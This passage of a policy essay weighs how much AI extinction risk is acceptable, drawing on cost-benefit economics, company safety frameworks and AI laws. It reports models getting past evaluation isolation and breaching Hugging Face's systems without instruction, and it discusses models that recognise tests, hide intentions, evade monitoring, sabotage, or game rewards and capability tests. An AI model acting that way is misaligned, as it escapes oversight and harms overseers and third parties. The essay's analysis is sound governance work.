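In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks public debate about AI neglects this rule. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In his view, people who dismiss the danger need to show that they are very unlikely to be wrong, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it.

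Price then takes a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species from aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. This figure is hard to apply to AI because it is a rate per flight, and Price does not say whether the equivalent for AI is a new model, a year of use or the whole technology. It also allows the same probability for killing everyone as for an accident to one aircraft, so by his own principle the limit should be much lower.

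In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2025, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that the human race would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He compared this figure with the background risk from asteroids, so Kent's objection to the asteroid test applies here too.

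At the other extreme, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if AI could answer humanity's greatest questions. He calls this his "Faust parameter". The table shows the expected number of deaths at each limit in a population of 8 billion.

| Proposed by | Highest acceptable chance | Applies to | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | AI development as a whole | 160 million |
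| Compton | 3 in a million | one bomb test | 24,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | unclear, taken from a single flight | 800 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million | one year | 80 |
| Kent | 1 in a million billion | one year | 0.000008 |

Published estimates of the risk from AI are far above nearly all of these limits. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit and 50 billion times Kent's. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is about a million times Russell's limit. If companies released 100 new models a year and each counted as one of Price's flights, his ceiling would allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the superforecasters' figure.

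Aaronson's 2% limit is the only one that any of the main estimates falls below. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%, while the subject experts' median in the same tournament was 3%. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts stop in 2100 and Aaronson's limit has no end date. The survey of AI researchers also set no time limit, so its 5% median can't be converted into an annual risk.

### Could a developer show that it meets a limit?

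Suppose a government adopted Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, and a company presented a safety case that, if sound, ruled out extinction. If the safety case were flawed, the chance of extinction that year would be 1 in 1,000. The company would then have to show that the chance of a flaw was below 1 in 100,000. That is at least 100 times lower than the estimated rate of flaws in medical papers, and the company would have to achieve it in a field with much weaker theory. Under Kent's limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion.

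Three independent arguments, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, would be enough to meet Russell's limit, because all three would be wrong only 8 times in a million. Making the arguments independent is difficult. A company might test how its model behaves, monitor it in use and examine its internal workings. If the model could recognise tests and hide its intentions, all three methods might fail for the same reason.

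Häggström thinks existing tests cannot settle the matter. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and users have found new abilities in models months after release. Testing also assumes that the model is not deceiving the testers, which is one of the things they need to find out. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because people do not understand how the systems work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard way to calculate it.

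Developers can still make a good case that many systems are safe. Nobody knows how a chess program could end the world, so its developer doesn't need to calculate the risk. The case gets harder to make as systems gain the abilities needed for a takeover. No developer can currently show that the risk from a system that might outwit its overseers is below one in a million, let alone one in a million billion. A strict numerical limit would therefore effectively ban such systems until the science improved. Lawmakers who want that result could say so directly instead of asking companies for numbers they would have to invent.

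### The risk of not building AI

Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because humanity faces other threats that AI might help remove. A limit on the risk from AI alone doesn't account for that benefit. Someone who cares only about survival should compare the total risk with AI to the total risk without it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. That leaves about 7 points for all other causes. On those figures, AI would increase the total risk even if it removed every other danger. If AI added only a 2% risk, which Aaronson would accept, it would have to reduce the other risks by more than a quarter to lower the total. It might instead increase some of them, for example by helping terrorists design a pathogen.

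Advanced AI could also usually be delayed rather than abandoned. If the other risks are spread evenly over the century, they come to about 0.07% a year, so waiting ten years would expose humanity to about 0.7 percentage points of risk that AI might have prevented. The delay would be worthwhile if researchers used it to reduce the danger from AI from 10% to 9.3%. These figures cover only humanity's survival, and leave out the lives AI might save and the wealth it might create in the meantime. But they show that other dangers are a weak reason to hurry unless those dangers are much larger than Ord thinks or extra time would hardly make AI safer.

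Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one product at a time. If a 2% risk were acceptable for one new model, companies could claim the same allowance for the next. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity had survived would be slightly below half. A limit on total risk would have to cover all developers together, and someone would have to divide it among them.

Competition makes this harder. Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him the companies were in a race they could not pull out of. If one company stopped at its limit while less careful rivals continued, the world might be no safer. It could be less safe if the company that stopped had been doing the most to prevent a disaster.

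## How much should a government pay to lower the risk?

Agencies that regulate road safety and air pollution usually ask whether a safety measure is worth its cost, rather than starting from a maximum acceptable risk. To answer that, they need a price for small reductions in the chance of death. Economists have applied the same price to human extinction, and their estimates of how much to spend range from nothing to more than a fifth of national output every year.

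### The value of a statistical life

The price comes from what people will pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure this. Researchers can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

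Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, used this price to ask what protection from AI is worth. For Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the basic case is a 1% risk of death, and the value to each person of removing it is

1% × $10 million = $100,000

This is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $86,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment out at roughly 5–10% of income a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

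The multiplication goes beyond the evidence, because studies of wages and safety purchases usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. The basic case also assumes that money can remove the risk completely.

### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones's full model drops both of these simplifications. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and each further dollar given up hurts more than the last. The danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%, and half of that is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending one year's national output would remove half of the rest. If S is total spending, measured in years of national output, the remaining risk is

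0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^S

When Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of output per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
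| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend can also be zero. In the model, this happens if only a tenth of the risk is removable, if spending a year's output would remove only a tenth of the removable part, or if the initial risk is only 0.1%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He concludes that the United States should probably spend at least 1% of its output, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year.

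These results are hard to reconcile with the basic case. In the baseline, spending a year's output costs $86,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. The spending looks worthwhile in the model because Jones's equations seem to count only one year of the sacrifice, although it lasts for ten. If one counts all ten years and changes nothing else, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero.

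Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher or safety work is more effective. If the initial risk were 5%, spending a year's output on safety work would lower it by 1.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $125,000 a person. Counting all ten years, the best level of spending would then be about 8% of output a year.

Jones assumed a level of effectiveness because nobody has measured one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses far more favourable assumptions. It models a company that devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. In one scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months. These figures rest on judgements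 about risk and do not estimate the real probability of catastrophe, but safety research would be worth far more than it costs if it were even a small fraction as productive as this.

### The case without distant generations

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of programmes that the US government could fund. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, caused by nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. They use Ord's estimates to calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

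Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, that reduction would save, on average, about 180,000 lives in a US population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

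Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. If the whole benefit came after ten years, at the highest standard rate of 7% a year, it would be worth

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package therefore passes the test even on assumptions chosen to make passing hard. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs. The calculation leaves out benefits to foreigners, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

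The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's argument is the figure of 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement. The figure also implies that their package is about 22 times as effective per dollar as the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline, which explains most of the gap between the two cases.

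AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, so we can infer little about AI spending from the package's overall result. On the same cautious assumptions, though, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about 1.5 in 100,000. If the risk from AI is even 1% a decade, the money would have to remove only about a 650th of it. This is a good argument for spending the first billions of dollars, but not for spending several per cent of national output.

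Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, like FN lines, leaves out a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. Analysts would have to estimate separately what people would pay to keep control of their future.

### Counting future generations

The sums become enormous if people not yet born count as much as people alive today. Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

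Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not act on such figures. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. This argument is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. Delaying advanced AI for a long time might lower the risk substantially but cost living people more than they would be willing to pay.

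Shulman and Thornley would account for future generations through voters' preferences. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, two American legal scholars, argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. People may become willing to pay more when they think about the question. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

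The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that the enormous values are mistaken even if future lives count fully. His objection is that preventing extinction this century does not secure the next billion years, because humanity could still die out in any later century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century.

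*High risk, low reward* develops the point with a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity would probably not last much longer. If people lower this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, they gain f × v, where v is the value of one century of human life. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2% to begin with. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

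Thorstad applied similar reasoning to an estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved. If the extinction risk from all causes is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, it rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

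The main way to avoid this conclusion is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the danger is high now but will soon become very low. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving it now would be worth about 100 centuries of human life instead of half a century. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has little support. Without it, the astronomical figures do not hold, and a government should not base its budget on them.

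His objections do not affect a calculation limited to people alive today. In that calculation, prevention is worth more when the estimated risk is higher, because cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves ten times as many living people as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. Living people may still be reluctant to pay. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it.

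### Accepting risk for growth and longer lives

Governments could also reduce the risk by giving up advanced AI and its benefits. An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), models how much risk those benefits might justify. In its example, an AI technology makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. In the model, people should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year, because ten is the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer.

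How long people should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. People should use the technology for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the previous one. They should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not start using the technology in either case.

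Jones also calculated the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting in exchange for a permanent benefit.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or more, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as wealth grows, so even unlimited wealth is not worth much risk. Longer lives can justify more risk, because for an individual a lower chance of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher chance of dying because of AI. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

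A γ of 1 or less implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth, which Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* found that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to build AI that can outperform people at every valuable task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that the tasks AI cannot yet do will delay the economic gains, while the dangers may come sooner. Growth alone is therefore a poor reason to accept a serious risk of extinction.

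The case for accepting a large risk depends on AI bringing medical progress that people could not get more safely. Narrower AI systems built for medical research might deliver much of that progress, an option Jones raised in slides from August 2025. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is much worse would accept less risk.

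Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction a subject of study, has recently made the trade-off sharper. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance x that it killed everyone satisfied

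(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also models delay, and finds that waiting is often best when the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress, though the best delay is usually less than ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 0.8% of humanity each year. By the same reasoning, a year's delay would benefit people now alive, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A reduction that large seems achievable early in a serious safety programme. The prospect of much longer lives also raises the value of safety research, since people would lose those extra years if the launch went wrong.

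### Avoiding the worst outcome

All these calculations need a probability, and experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has examined the maximin rule, which doesn't require a probability. Under this rule, officials choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

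If a licensing system for advanced AI cost 1% of national output, or $860 a person, and entirely removed a risk of extinction, it would pass a cost-benefit test that values each life at $10 million as long as the risk was above about 1 in 12,000. An official who follows maximin would adopt the system however small the risk was.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argues that this is usually a bad way to regulate, because it ignores both how unlikely the worst case may be and what people give up to avoid it. But he thinks the rule can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding it does not require giving up too much. Advanced AI comes close to meeting the second condition. Experts do offer probabilities, but they have no agreed method for estimating them.

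The usual objection is that the rule can forbid every option. Sunstein himself had made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any action that might cause serious harm. Precautions can cause serious harm too. Advanced AI might exterminate humanity if governments allow it, but if they ban it, humanity might die in an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped, or in a war over enforcing the ban. Extinction is then the worst outcome of every option, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another.

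Officials can resolve this deadlock only by judging which path to extinction is more likely. That means relying on probability again, but a rough comparison is enough, which is far less than anyone would need to show that a system met Kent's limit. Ord estimates that AI is a larger danger than all other causes combined, so an official who accepts his figures has a reason to treat AI as the worst case to avoid.

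The answer then depends on Sunstein's condition about cost. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents and let inspectors examine their most capable systems would cost little compared with the possible loss. A permanent ban on advanced AI is much harder to defend on that condition, because it would also mean giving up any cures such systems might find, and nobody can assign a probability to those either.

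## What limits do AI companies and AI laws set?

California requires the largest AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and those companies publish rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most policies and laws of this kind depend on signs that a model can do something dangerous, and none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

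A risk threshold is the most risk a company or regulator will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm. Aircraft and nuclear plants have similar limits. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the two.

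"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they directly limit how likely and how bad a harm may be. But estimates of risk from AI are very unreliable, and it is easier to test what a model can do. The paper therefore advises companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

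To get from one to the other, a company needs a risk model, which sets out the steps between a model's abilities and the harm. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that AI enables a mass poisoning. Fifty groups want to carry one out, and without AI each has a one in a million chance of succeeding in a given year. AI uses up the whole allowance if it adds two in a million to each group's chance, since

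50 × 2/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

A model that triples a group's chances would then reach the capability threshold. If a new model raised them tenfold, the company would need safeguards that stop at least 39 of the 50 groups from getting the model's help. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to find.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. But a numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them, and think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the thresholds.

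At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The pledge allowed them to define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, and the leading companies have done so. They have not published the risk thresholds that should come first, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk the capability thresholds allow.

### From a capability finding to safeguards

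The main company policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI is rewriting. The table compares how they treat AI's ability to do AI research, the ability most closely tied to a loss of control.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the policy addresses | "Catastrophic risk", including existential threats | "Severe harm", without a figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
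| Threshold for automated research | Models could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Response | Tighter security and monitoring, and a published risk report | Very high security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
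| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body | Company leaders, advised by a safety group |
| Permitted probability of catastrophe | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests with alert thresholds slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches a critical level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected, they may take into account that releasing Google's would add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, the total risk could keep rising even though each release seemed to add little.

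Google DeepMind has a lower tier of risk thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers models that might be able to get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. These models need a risk assessment before release or risky internal use, but not before further development. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

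Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe. For models with access to sensitive systems, developers should argue that the models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. They might show that a model cannot sabotage their work unnoticed, or that staff monitor it closely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

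Anthropic once committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. The argument about competition is serious, but the remaining commitment is weakest in a close race with careless rivals, when the danger is probably greatest.

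### When OpenAI's model reached the top threshold

On paper, OpenAI has the strictest rule. It requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development for models at its "Critical" level. At the "Critical" level, the company must also halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged to Constantin (2026) that the company was not monitoring the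 model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its research systems more strictly and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some training of Astra continued under the new controls.

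On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. The threshold had therefore slowed OpenAI down, at real expense. But the company's framework had left the Critical safeguards to be worked out later, so OpenAI was still designing them when it already had a model that might need them. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

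The Hugging Face breach exposed a more basic weakness of capability thresholds, which protect people only if the company recognises a dangerous ability before the model uses it.

### Why the companies avoid numbers

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become too dangerous, or which safeguards would be enough. It found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Google DeepMind says the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

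OpenAI would like to write safety cases for training as well as for release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of some harms, including loss of control. It promises to keep the risk within "acceptable levels" but gives no figure for them.

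These are good reasons to doubt that a company could prove it met a numerical limit, but weaker reasons not to state one. A company could publicly accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe while admitting that its estimates were poor. Outsiders could still argue about whether the limit was too high and whether the evidence came close to showing that the company met it.

Publishing a limit would also be awkward for a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10–25% chance of catastrophe from AI in general, not only from Anthropic's models. Even so, a company whose leader holds that view would struggle to name a limit that both reassured the public and let the company keep working.

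### What the laws require

Company frameworks came first, and GovAI notes that they became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table covers California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, without a figure |
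| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents | Similar | Assess and reduce systemic risks, document safeguards, report serious incidents |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
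| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

In California, AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies choose these thresholds themselves, and the state can fine them for breaking their own rules but not for writing weak ones.

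New York nearly went further than California. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 used a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The amendments that brought the law into line with California's removed the ban.

The EU code requires more of companies. Signatories must decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, describe them in measurable tiers, and hold back any model that exceeds the accepted levels. They must all assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. Companies propose the tiers themselves and can define them by capability. The highest of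 OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory".

The limits on computing power are also becoming a poor way to identify dangerous models. Koessler and colleagues recommended using them only as a first filter. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some more capable than any earlier model. On that figure, California's rules for new frontier models would not apply to those models.

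### Do any of these rules demand more for extinction?

No law in the table requires more of a company for a risk of human extinction than for a risk of a far smaller disaster. In California, a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of eight billion deaths fall into the same category, with the same duties and the same maximum fine. Even an FN line with a slope of 1 would require the larger accident to be about 160 million times rarer than the smaller one.

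The EU code has no separate standard for harm that nobody could recover from, but it comes slightly closer to one. It calls for effort in proportion to the risk, and it lists being hard or impossible to reverse among the features that can help make a risk systemic.

California's definition also leaves out some existential risks. It covers only harm that arises from a single incident, so it excludes gradual disempowerment. A takeover that killed no one and damaged little property would not count as catastrophic either.

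Company policies get stricter as models become more dangerous. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model could help an expert create a new pathogen, which might kill millions, the company must halt development until it has specified stronger safeguards. None of the three policies has a stricter tier for extinction. Anthropic names existential threats, but puts them in the same category as the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The closest it comes to a special standard is another recommendation to the industry, that developers demand "very high evidentiary standards" once AI can automate AI research, since AI systems might have tampered with the evidence of their own safety.

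### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. One category, existential safety, covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people. In the index published in December 2025, none of the eight companies scored above a D in that category, although the best overall grade was a C+. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, but the new versions still contain no worked-out plan for controlling superintelligence.

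Experts also doubt how much the law can do. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they grew more sceptical about most options as the study went on.

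The ranking is weak evidence against strict rules. The experts judged whether each measure was desirable and feasible, so one that would work well could score badly because politicians seemed unlikely to adopt it. They also answered in January and February 2025, before California and New York passed their laws and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### A proposed limit on ability

In October 2026 OpenAI called for "pacing the frontier", or keeping AI development from getting ahead of safety work. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They also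 said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. A company can measure perplexity, unlike the probability of extinction, and outsiders could check the result if all companies used the same text.

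Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text prediction. That could make matters worse, because a model trained by rewards may learn to earn them without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI lists this among the behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve.

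Companies could add tests of practical ability to the limit, but they would have to agree on the tests and keep models from learning to pass or fail them deliberately. Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's proposal, someone would still have to judge which safeguards are adequate at each limit.

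## How do national risk assessments treat AI catastrophe?

Judging those safeguards requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it could be. Governments already rank other dangers by likelihood and severity in national risk assessments. Britain publishes much of its method, so outsiders can see where an AI catastrophe might fit and where it is excluded.

### From scenario to register

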